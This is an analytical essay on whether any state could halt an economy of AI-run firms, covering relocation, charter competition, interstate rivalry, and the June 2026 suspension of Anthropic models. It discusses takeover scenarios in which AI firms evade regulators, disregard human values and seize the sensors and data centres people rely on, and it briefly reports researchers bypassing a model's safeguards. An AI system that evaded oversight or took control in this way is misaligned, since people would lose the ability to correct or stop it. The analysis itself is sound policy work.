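# Could any state halt an AI-run economy? Relocation, rival states and control of chips

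## How state borders could defeat a halt to an AI-run economy

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems do the managing and most of the work, with little or no human decision-making. An AI-run economy is made up of many such firms trading largely with one another. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander described something close to this, which he called an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that operates without people and gradually comes to disregard their values. Later writers on AI risk have built on the idea with scenarios in which governments notice the danger and want to stop the firms but never do. One reason they give is that the world has many governments, so a firm that one state bans might carry on in another, and a state that gives up its AI-run firms might lose wealth and military strength to a state that keeps them.

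If that is right, no single state can impose an effective halt, meaning a binding stop to the operation or expansion of AI-run firms. A state could pass the law and close the firms on its own territory, but this might not do any good, and a government that expected it to fail might not try.

### Two stories from 2021

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes one of these scenarios, the "production web", in several versions. In the basic version, technology companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a company's cash flows and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so the software spreads through almost every industry, and mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and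 utilities begin to trade with each other. Once they are joined by manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, the group needs no input from other companies. Goods become plentiful and cheap. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and the companies' real goals turn out to leave no room for people. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch, an AI researcher, then varies the details to show that the ending does not depend on who takes which step. In version 1b, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In version 1d, the sequence takes a couple of years, because automated organisations on the internet make deals with almost every major company within 150 days.

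In version 1c, the one where borders matter, the banks automate too, to keep up with the flow of transactions. Governments demand regular, detailed reports from the companies and their banks on their spending, how it serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then adopt looser rules to attract production web companies. Their economies boom, with growth in GDP, export revenue, and goods and services for their citizens. Countries with stricter rules eventually loosen them or, in Critch's phrase, "fall behind in significance".

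The rules in that passage are mainly reporting rules, and nobody in the story has yet tried to ban anything. When some people later ask their governments to shut the production web down, Critch has the effort fail for a domestic reason, because governments could succeed only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. So version 1c shows borders weakening regulation. Saying that borders would also defeat a halt extends the story, and there are arguments for and against doing so. A host country stands to gain more from a ban elsewhere than from burdensome paperwork elsewhere, because whole firms would want to relocate. But a state that resorts to a ban has probably been frightened by something, and the same thing may frighten the countries that would otherwise take the firms in. In version 1c, those countries compete for the companies before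 anyone is certain that the companies are dangerous.

The story also assumes that the countries with looser rules pull so far ahead that the others have to follow. A reviewer on the forum where Critch published it objected to the broader assumption that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. The reviewer noted that customers can rebel and that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time. Countries may be able to as well. A large, rich one could probably live with slower growth for years, though perhaps not if its neighbours were growing as fast as they do in the story.

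Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems try to do what people intend), published his own story the same year, after Critch's reminded him of it. Machine learning systems run factories, shipping and construction, design new drones and help the US defence department decide what to buy. People can no longer judge the designs themselves, so they rely on results, such as shareholders getting their money and cities coming through war games safely. For a while they still understand enough to shut everything down, or at least to leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would have to accept military irrelevance. The Americans even have good AI forecasts of what would happen if they stopped and China did not. Nobody stops, and the machines eventually seize the sensors and data centres that people rely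 on to detect trouble.

In Christiano's story, the obstacle to a halt is fear of a rival; no firm moves abroad and no country tries to attract one. He did not offer the story as a forecast, and wrote that it made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. It takes place over about three years, the fast end of his guess of 3 to 30, and he thought a much slower version would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems. When a reader asked whether governments could use AI negotiators to broker an international agreement to stop, Christiano replied that he did not think this infeasible and that it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure he had described.

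### Relocation, replacement and interstate competition

The stories run together three things that could happen once a state imposes a halt on its own territory.

The firms may relocate. Moving all or part of a firm to the place whose rules suit it best is called jurisdictional arbitrage, and the countries with looser rules in version 1c are counting on it.

Foreign firms may also take over the business of the firms that stopped, without anything having to move. If a state closes an AI-run steelmaker, its customers can order from an AI-run steelmaker abroad, which grows to meet the demand. This is closest to Critch's main point. His term "robust agent-agnostic process" means a process that keeps going no matter who carries out its steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one walker is distracted, the rest carry on. He argues that shutting down individual companies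 will not be enough to end a process driven by competition, because competition selects for whichever company produces faster. He adds that it is sometimes easier to change the whole group's plan than to hold back one member. Applied to states, that would be a reason to expect more from an agreement among many states than from a halt by one.

Relocation and replacement together make up leakage, the share of a restricted activity that reappears abroad. Suppose a state closes AI-run firms with a yearly output of 100. If the firms that move rebuild 20 elsewhere and foreign competitors pick up another 30, leakage is 50 per cent, and the halt has removed half of that activity from the world. Whether this counts as failure depends on the purpose of the halt. A state that wants to keep its own institutions under human control may not care much what happens overseas. If the danger is global, as it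 is in both stories, the half that survives matters a great deal, and so does its growth rate. At 50 per cent growth a year, an AI-run sector cut by half would regain its old size in about 1.7 years.

The remaining channel is interstate competition, the rivalry between states for wealth, investment or military strength. It can defeat a halt even when leakage is zero, with no firm leaving and no customer switching. A rival state with its own AI-run firms still pulls ahead, because its firms keep growing while the halting state's have stopped. This is the case Christiano describes. Leakage could also be high while the strategic loss stayed modest, as might happen if many firms fled to a small, friendly country.

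The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. Against relocation, a state can try to keep the firm's assets from leaving, for instance with export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send specified goods, software or services abroad. These controls do not prevent replacement, because the foreign competitor already has its own plant and software. To prevent that, the state would have to act on the competitor, perhaps through a market-access rule (a condition that foreign firms must meet to sell in its market) or by cutting off the chips that the competitor's AI runs on. A market-access rule has little effect on a large rival state whose AI-run firms can survive on sales at home and in third countries. To deal with the rival, a government needs either an agreement that both sides expect to hold or some way to slow the other side down. A policy that worked well on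 one channel could fail to address the other two, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, the number of factories that have moved to escape a tax is a poor guide to whether a government would accept military inferiority.

### A halt is different from a development pause

Most of the debate in 2026 about slowing AI concerns a development pause, which would stop or slow the building of more capable AI while existing systems stay in use. A halt would instead apply to the firms that use AI to run themselves, and it could in principle let research laboratories continue their work. In both stories, people consider a halt but fail to carry it out. Critch's characters want to return their economies to "more human-centric production norms", and Christiano's think of scrapping the new factories or letting them stand idle.

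A development pause binds the small group of companies that train the most capable models on very large numbers of chips. A halt binds anyone, in any industry, who lets AI manage a business, and that AI may be an ordinary model that thousands of other customers also use. A halt also takes away goods, services and income that people already rely on, whereas a pause means going without improvements that nobody has yet.

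A rival's temptation differs between a pause and a halt for the same reason. A state that refuses to join a pause eventually gets better AI, and perhaps a decisive lead, while one that refuses to join a halt gets orders and investment immediately. It is not obvious which temptation is harder to resist, and an argument that states could agree on one measure does not by itself show that they could agree on the other.

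A pause on AI development and a halt to an AI-run economy overlap when AI-run firms develop AI themselves. This happens in Critch's basic version, where a production web company develops an "engineer-assistant" that can upgrade the management software. By then, a pause that covered only specialist laboratories would miss part of the development, and a halt would stop some of it as a side effect. An early enough pause might prevent an AI-run economy from forming, but one that came after the firms had taken over an industry would leave them in place with the software they already had.

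### The parts of an AI-run firm

Some parts of a firm can escape a halt more easily than others because they are easier to move.

- **The legal seat** is the place of registration, whose law determines whether the firm can sign contracts, own property and be sued, the three powers that Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, lists for an AI agent's company under a proposal in the US state of Delaware.
- **The model weights** are the files of numbers that hold what an AI system learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the system.
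- **The data centres** are the buildings full of specialised chips, with their power supply and cooling, in which the AI does its work.
- **The factories**, along with mines, warehouses and shops, make, store and hand over whatever physical goods the firm sells.
- **The customers** are the people, companies and governments that pay the firm, and they mostly stay where they are when it leaves.

An AI-run consultancy could be easier to move to another country than an AI-run steelmaker. The consultancy might consist of little more than a legal seat, rented computing and a list of clients, while most of the steelmaker's value is in its factories and equipment.

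### AI-run firms at the end of 2026

The clearest cases of AI-run business so far are very small. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses, began with a vending machine in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic and within a year was operating AI-run stores and cafés (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In its San Francisco shop, which opened in April, an AI agent named Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Luna also screened applicants, interviewed them by telephone and hired two full-time workers (Shopifreaks 2026, *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores*). But Andon Labs signed the three-year lease (blooloop, *Andon Market*), and people staff the shop, so AI does the managing there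 but not most of the work. The managing is also uneven: Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the agent in charge of the company's café there ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Another start-up, Skyfall AI, plans to buy an online business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it (Gil 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). These are experiments, and a shop or café that sells to the public is a long way from an economy in which AI-run firms trade mainly with one another.

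Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered, has a draft bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) describes a 30-month trial under state supervision. A company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and its agent would make business decisions without routine human supervision. One member, a person or another entity, would have to keep the company adequately funded but would generally not be responsible for its liabilities, except in cases such as fraud. Supporters say that a legal identity makes an AI system's actions traceable and gives injured parties someone to sue. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the bill protects owners from too much liability.

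Argentina's government has gone further and sent its Congress a bill for "non-human corporations", in which human shareholders would be optional. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, points out that even the most autonomous form needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. In August, senators were still divided over the plan, according to La Prensa's *Senado* (2026).

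The motives resemble those in version 1c. President Javier Milei's bill is meant to attract foreign investors and businesses, according to The News International's *Argentina to become world's first country to introduce 'AI-Automated' company* (2026). In Delaware, where corporate taxes and fees already supply about a third of the state's revenue, the official who presented the plan pointed to the formation fees such companies could bring in, TechSpot reports. Delaware's draft would also exempt many of the records these companies give regulators from the state's freedom of information law, Quinn notes, though regulators would still see them.

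Both proposals aim to attract firms' legal seats, the easiest part of a firm to move, without requiring firms to move data centres or factories. Unlike Critch's competing countries, Delaware is also subject to federal law. In October James Comer, chair of the US House oversight committee, demanded documents about the plan and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states may do with AI. Argentina has no higher government that could pass such a law.

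## The case that no single state could stop AI-run firms

Company-law scholars and American politicians reach this conclusion by different routes. The scholars look at how easily a company can change its legal home and doubt that any government could keep software from running companies. The politicians say that if the United States slowed down, China would take the lead. Neither group sets out a complete argument, but their claims fit together. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

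1. If one state closes the AI-run firms on its territory, some of them move abroad, or foreign firms take over their customers, or both.
2. At least one other state gains from AI-run firms, through taxes, fees, investment or military strength, and lets them operate.
3. The halting state therefore loses income, and over time it loses military strength relative to the states that carried on.
4. Governments can see this coming, and they fear the loss more than they value whatever safety a halt on their own territory would buy. So no state halts first.
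5. A state that halts anyway comes under growing pressure from voters, investors and its own armed forces, and lifts the halt before it has done much good.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

The premises support two separate claims. One is that a halt by a single state would not stop the activity, which requires only the first two premises. The other is that no government would impose such a halt or keep it in place, which depends on the losses and how governments weigh them. The premise about reversal matters only if a state imposes a halt despite the losses it expects.

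The argument does not depend on firms relocating. Suppose AI-run firms could not move, because their factories were too heavy and customs officers stopped their chips at the border. Foreign firms could still take over their customers, and a rival state with its own AI-run firms would still pull ahead, as in Christiano's story. So evidence that AI-run firms are hard to move would weaken the argument without refuting it.

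The premise about host states requires only one willing country. If 190 countries each had a 2 per cent chance of taking the firms in, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 98 per cent. But countries don't decide independently, because a powerful state can pressure all of them at once. And a country with no spare electricity and few chips can offer a firm little beyond legal registration. The number of countries therefore matters a lot for legal seats and much less for data centres or steel mills.

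Most of the difficulty lies in the claim that governments fear the loss more than they value the safety. A government that weighed the two would halt alone if

*r × D > C*

where *D* is the harm it expects from AI-run firms worldwide if nobody halts, *r* is the share of that harm its own halt would prevent, and *C* is what the halt would cost it. Say a state hosts 40 per cent of the world's AI-run activity and half of what it closes reappears abroad. Its halt then removes 20 per cent of the total. If harm rises in proportion to activity, *r* is 0.2, and the halt is worth imposing whenever the expected harm is more than five times the cost. A government that took the production web seriously, with its exhausted farmland and oxygen, would put the harm far above that.

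So for a government that believes in the danger, the argument needs another premise. One possibility is that *r* is close to zero, because whatever part of the AI-run economy survives keeps growing until it does the same damage a few years later. The halt would then only delay the damage, though the delay could be very useful if people used it to make the firms safer. Another possibility is that *C* is enormous, because the government thinks falling behind a rival would be about as bad as the danger itself. Otherwise the argument has to assume that governments won't believe in the danger until it is too late to act. People who agree that no halt would happen often differ on which of these reasons they hold.

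### How software can control a company

The legal literature gives the most detailed support for the claim that firms can leave. Much of it builds on the work of Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, who worked out how to put a computer program in charge of an American limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners can put almost any terms in its operating agreement, the contract that sets out how the company makes decisions. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern 2016) explains that an enforceable agreement can therefore give legal effect to the state of an algorithm. For example, if the agreement requires the company to buy whatever a certain program selects, the program's selections become the company's decisions.

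The remaining problem is to get rid of the human owners. In the simplest version, described in Bayern (2021), *In the Company of Robots*, the company ends up with no members at all and only software controlling it. It is doubtful that every state's law allows this. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued that under New York's statute, and under a uniform act that serves as a model for state law, an LLC without members can exist only briefly. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, also finds the memberless version questionable but accepts another method of Bayern's, which uses two companies:

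1. A person sets up two LLCs, A and B, with identical operating agreements that put an autonomous system in control.
2. The person makes A a member of B, and B a member of A.
3. The person withdraws from both.

Each company now has one member, the other company, so the rules on memberless companies don't apply. Bayern (2019) wrote in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the software can then use the companies to make contracts, own property, sue and be sued. The software can be simple. One of Bayern's examples is a program that runs a network of vending machines and pays people to install and stock them.

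Bayern at first thought legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes to prevent this. In a 2021 Cambridge Blog interview, *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations*, he called such structures "very hard to prevent even if regulators wanted to", because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to get the same result. He added that Vermont and Wyoming had passed statutes that came close to protecting the technique.

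### LoPucki on the competition for charters

Lynn LoPucki, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, took Bayern's method as a warning. LoPucki defines an "algorithmic entity" as a company or other legal person controlled by an algorithm that makes decisions without human participation and that no human can still modify. This definition is narrower than "AI-run firms", some of which keep a few people in charge. LoPucki argues in four steps that no single government could regulate algorithmic entities.

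First, algorithms can lawfully control companies almost everywhere. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States and picked the most promising type of company in each. All eight require a company to have an owner from the start, which rules out memberless companies, but they let another company be that owner. Several require a human in some official post. LoPucki found that, except in Switzerland and China, this person looks like an agent whom the algorithm could hire and instruct. The human partners of an Indian limited liability partnership, for instance, mainly file documents and answer for penalties.

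Second, companies can change their legal home without moving anything else. A company can sell its assets to a new company abroad and dissolve itself, merge into a foreign company, or in some places convert directly into one. LoPucki found at least one way for companies to move in and one way to move out in six of the eight jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction and company type | Human post required | Routes for changing legal home |
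|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Asset sale, merger or conversion |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | None | Asset sale |
| United Kingdom company | One director | Asset sale; merger with companies from European or treaty countries |
| China LLC | One director and one supervisor | None |
| Germany GmbH | One director | Asset sale; merger or conversion within Europe or under treaties |
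| Japan LLC | One representative | None |
| India limited liability partnership | Two designated partners | Asset sale; merger or conversion in two stages |
| Switzerland LLC | One managing director | Asset sale or merger; conversion outwards only |

*As LoPucki found in 2018.*

Delaware goes further and lets a foreign company become a Delaware company while continuing to exist under its old law. LoPucki points out that this would let an algorithmic entity leave its other jurisdiction quickly if the government there turned hostile. A company also does not have to do any business in the place that charters it. In 1999, the European Court of Justice held that a company formed in the United Kingdom, with no operations there, could do all its business in Denmark and so avoid Denmark's stricter rules on starting capital.

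The third step is that governments may not know who controls a company. Delaware asks for the name of whoever files the papers, an address in the state and a contact person, but neither the filer nor the contact needs to know who controls the company. LoPucki tested this by filing a Delaware corporation's 2016 annual report without naming any directors. The state took the payment and still listed the corporation as being in good standing the following August. In a larger test that LoPucki cites, researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity document at all.

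Finally, governments compete to sell charters. Fees and taxes from companies supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s, and other small jurisdictions depend on similar income. A state that banned algorithmic control would lose customers to one that allowed it, and the companies would still be formed. LoPucki concludes that rules against algorithmic entities could not work until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted them. The Delaware and Argentine bills suggest that the competition now extends to AI-run companies, which was only a prediction in 2018.

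### Beneficial-ownership reporting since 2025

LoPucki thought algorithmic entities would be easier to detect if every company had to report its beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it. An algorithmic entity would then have to reveal what it was or name a false owner. Investigators of corporate crime had found that front men usually confess when the police confront them, so naming a false owner would be risky.

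By 2018 a bill to require such reports had been before the US Congress for nearly a decade, and one tracking service had given an earlier version a 1 per cent chance of passing. LoPucki turned out to be too pessimistic about the requirement, at least for a while. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and companies began reporting to the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, in 2024. But in March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, including the Delaware companies and others that worried LoPucki. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they could leave out American owners.

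The 2021 law would not have been enough to stop AI-run firms anyway. It did not forbid software from running a company, and an AI-run firm could have truthfully reported its human shareholders while its AI kept making all the decisions. To enforce a halt, a state would need to know how a firm makes its decisions, which a list of owners does not show.

### Why a charter may not matter much

A state can close an AI-run steelmaker without revoking its charter. It can cut off the power, seize the plant, freeze the bank accounts or arrest the people who keep the furnaces running, wherever the steelmaker is registered. LoPucki accepts much of this, writing that a government can seize any assets a foreign company keeps on its territory and can make obedience to its rules a condition of doing business there. But LoPucki argues that governments rarely use these powers to regulate companies formed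 elsewhere, and instead defer to the law of the place that chartered them.

That is weak evidence about whether a state could halt AI-run firms, though it may be true of ordinary companies. The rules on which governments defer mostly concern a company's internal arrangements, such as who elects the directors and what the owners must disclose, so a government gives up little by deferring. A government frightened enough to close a whole class of firms would have much stronger reasons to act against foreign ones on its own soil.

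Part of LoPucki's case still holds despite this reply. Officials still have to tell AI-run firms from others, and secrecy about who controls a company makes that harder, especially when the company is a small online business. A large firm would find it harder to hide. LoPucki notes that an algorithm could secretly control a company listed on an American stock exchange only by committing securities fraud.

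The software is also harder to seize than a factory, because an intelligent program could keep encrypted copies of itself in several countries. LoPucki acknowledges that governments might manage to regulate algorithms directly but assumes that they won't, because settling the question would take a technical analysis outside the article's scope. If that assumption is wrong, being able to change charters easily matters much less, since a friendly registrar does little for a company if governments can find and switch off the software that controls it.

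Charter competition also does little to show that a halt would be costly. When a firm changes only its registration, the old state loses some fees to the new one, but the jobs, factories and most of the tax base may stay. A large state would hardly abandon a halt over those fees. LoPucki does give one reason to expect a state to reverse a halt, though. American law lets companies spend money to influence elections, and algorithmic entities could probably do so without revealing what they are, so they might campaign against the rules meant to stop them.

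### Competition between states

Losses large enough to deter a government from stopping AI-run firms would have to come from rivalry between states. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over this work, governments have less reason to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect geopolitical competition to speed this up, because a state that keeps people in jobs that AI does better risks losing economic and military ground to states that don't.

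This argument concerns the pressure on states to adopt AI, and it does not directly show that a state could not halt AI-run firms. A government could put AI into its ministries and army because its rivals had done so, and still close AI-run companies once it saw them as a threat. It could also exempt the uses it needed for defence and shut down the rest. For the argument to show that a halt would fail, the same pressure would also have to outweigh a government's fear of losing control, and the inequality above leaves that open.

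A government would be more likely to reverse a halt if it waited until AI-run firms supplied much of its revenue. By then it would depend on the firms it was trying to close, and less on the voters who wanted them closed. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how this dependence builds up, an early halt would be much easier to sustain than a late one. But a government acting early would have less evidence of danger to show the public.

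### What politicians and advisers said in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, replied, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later he said that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

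In June, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In September, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China took a clear lead in AI and that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In Bessent's view, falling behind would be so bad that almost no danger from AI could justify stopping alone.

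David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that companies that really wanted to slow down needed nobody's permission and should not present their request as pure altruism. He added that they might be liable if their products caused a major cyberattack. HKCNA's *記者問AI要不要“踩刹車”，特朗普先想到中國* (2026) reports these remarks and Trump's statements that America led China in AI and that whoever won in AI would win altogether.

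Johnson also said that the companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about China, because if slowing down gives China the lead, it does so whether companies choose it or a law requires it. Johnson could reply that a company can reverse its own decision within days while a law takes months to repeal, or that only a few companies would choose to slow down. Even so, someone who believed that losing the lead would be catastrophic should worry about voluntary slowdowns too. Some of the opposition to a moratorium may therefore be opposition to regulation in general, which would remain even if China stopped competing.

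Competition with China can also lead a government to adopt policies that would make a later halt harder. Revell (2026) reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that Bessent told Congress that developing more open-source AI in America was key to countering China. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can recall the copies. If a state released its best models to compete, foreign firms could use them to replace that state's own firms.

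Chinese objections to a slowdown rely less on the rivalry. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that China should not accept "restrictions that hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the South China Morning Post). Gao wanted regulation to focus on making AI systems trustworthy. Gao is an adviser, so the remarks do not commit the Chinese government. But in September the foreign ministry had answered the American calls by saying that China would continue the open, inclusive development of AI for everyone's benefit (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития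 ИИ*).

Eric Xu of the technology company Huawei said that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones report and should build faster, according to Stan (2026) in *‘Speed up their pace’*. This fits the version of the argument in which governments do not believe in the danger. A country that trails the leader may have less direct evidence of the danger, and so less reason to join a halt, even if it does not want to exploit one.

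Each side also uses the other's statements to justify its own position. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times (Qi, 2026), quotes Chinese experts who cite Johnson, Bessent and Amodei. They argue that those who want to slow down and those who refuse both aim to contain China and preserve American dominance. A Chinese adviser can cite American talk of winning as proof that a proposed slowdown is a trap, and Chinese refusals allow an American politician to argue that China would not stop.

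All these statements concern a development pause, not AI-run firms. The speakers were also arguing against a measure they did not think necessary, so their statements are weak evidence of what the same governments would do if they became frightened. Nor has the rivalry ruled out all cooperation. Later in September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents through a shared system, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Johnson rejected a transnational regulator but expected Trump and President Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another".

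The American and Chinese refusals differ in what might change them. Johnson's stated reason is that China would carry on, which would no longer apply if China credibly stopped. Gao's reason is that development comes first, and that would still apply if the United States stopped.

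## The case that one powerful state could

In the 1990s, lawyers had a similar argument about the internet. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, argued that controlling a territory no longer gave a government much control over what its residents did online. Messages crossed borders at almost the same speed and cost whatever the distance, and people often did not know where the computer at the other end was.

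David Johnson and David Post expected border controls on information to fail, at least in countries that wanted to take part in global commerce. There was too much traffic to inspect, and a determined user could disguise where a connection came from. They also thought such controls illegitimate. If Minnesota could regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans could open it, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies for the same reason, and every site would fall under every country's laws. They wanted governments to let online communities make most of their own rules.

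A decade later the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu replied in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that states govern the internet through the people, equipment and companies on their soil. If they were right, a powerful state might be able to govern AI-run firms in the same way.

### How states came to govern the internet

*Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007), a review of the book, describes its examples. In 2000 a French judge ordered Yahoo to block French users from online auctions of Nazi goods. Yahoo said it could not do this without removing the auctions for everyone. But the court could seize Yahoo's assets in France, and Yahoo took the auctions down. In 1998 Jon Postel, the computer scientist who managed the internet's addressing system, may have tried to take control of it. A White House official threatened to sue, and the US government kept control of the system.

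Governments also pressure intermediaries, such as search engines, internet providers and credit card companies. Users can get around a block by one of these, but most don't bother. Dependence on intermediaries also helps explain why Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea, failed as a haven for companies escaping regulation. No one would cooperate with the companies that based their services there.

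An AI-run firm depends on similar intermediaries. Wherever it is registered, it needs a data centre or cloud provider, a bank and an electricity supplier. A state with a large economy has many of these within its borders.

Kerr accepts that governments can enforce law online but thinks the examples leave out a lot. In Kerr's view, success depends on whom the law regulates, how much money and political support enforcement takes, how much compliance the law needs, and which side has the better technology at the time. On the first factor, a halt is easier to enforce against a large steelmaker than against thousands of small online businesses. Similarly, the record industry won lawsuits against the file-sharing companies Napster and Grokster but also had to sue thousands of individual users.

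These cases probably differ from a halt most in how much compliance they require. Goldsmith wrote of the Yahoo ruling that no border control is perfect, and that it need not be perfect to have the desired effect. France got what it wanted if most French users stopped seeing the auctions. A state worried only about its own institutions might likewise be content to close 95 per cent of the AI-run firms on its territory. If the danger were global, that would only delay it, because the other 5 per cent, growing by half each year, would return the sector to its old size in a little over seven years.

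The comparison with Sealand also has a weakness, because Sealand's customers needed to deal with ordinary companies, which could refuse their business. AI-run firms that trade mostly with one another would have less to fear from a boycott, although they would still need someone to supply them with land, power and chips.

### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

The US government recently showed how quickly it can act against a technology company at home. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its most advanced model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an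 official quoted by Axios and cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order the company received under export control law on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. It complied even though it thought the order was a mistake, and it argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases of advanced models.

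The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July. By then the government had obtained concessions as well as a delay. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing capacity for their tests.

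On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now licenses advanced models in practice, without explicit authority from Congress. An executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the administration still had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models it covered.

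So a powerful state can stop a company at home within hours, using existing laws. The order also affected customers far outside the United States, because they relied on a company in San Francisco to run the models. The administration took the country's best public model off the market when it became alarmed about security, despite the rivalry with China. This counts against the claim that governments always fear falling behind more than they value safety.

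This is limited evidence, though. The official quoted by Axios expected the models to stay locked down only until the government's own systems were better protected, perhaps a few weeks. A government that accepts a short delay may still refuse to close part of its economy indefinitely. Safety also may not have been the only motive. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic for months, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about the model or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

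The order was also much easier to enforce than a halt would be. It went to one company, whose human managers could object to it and obey it, and who controlled the servers on which the models ran. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an AI-run shop that used Fable 5 as its manager could have switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and opened as usual the next morning. To halt AI-run firms, the government would have had to find them or cut off every model good enough to run one.

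### What companies and governments abroad did

No foreign developer had to stop because Anthropic did. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Knowledge Atlas, a Chinese company better known as Z.ai, released a new model, GLM-5.2, and that its shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday after the order. Users can download GLM-5.2 and run it themselves, and the company advertised this openness as protection against models that "suddenly become unavailable". According to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, GLM-5.2 scored within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 on one important test of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost.

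The order explains at most part of this. Gordon also reports that Chinese companies supplied the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models, in the week of the order. But demand for Chinese models there had already overtaken demand for American ones, in large part because of price. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, charged $3.48 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output from its V4 Pro model, while the same amount from Fable 5 cost $50. DeepSeek said it was three to six months behind the best models.

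Anthropic tested several other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. If that ability was dangerous, switching off Fable 5 did not remove the danger. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints, which makes access to chips more important.

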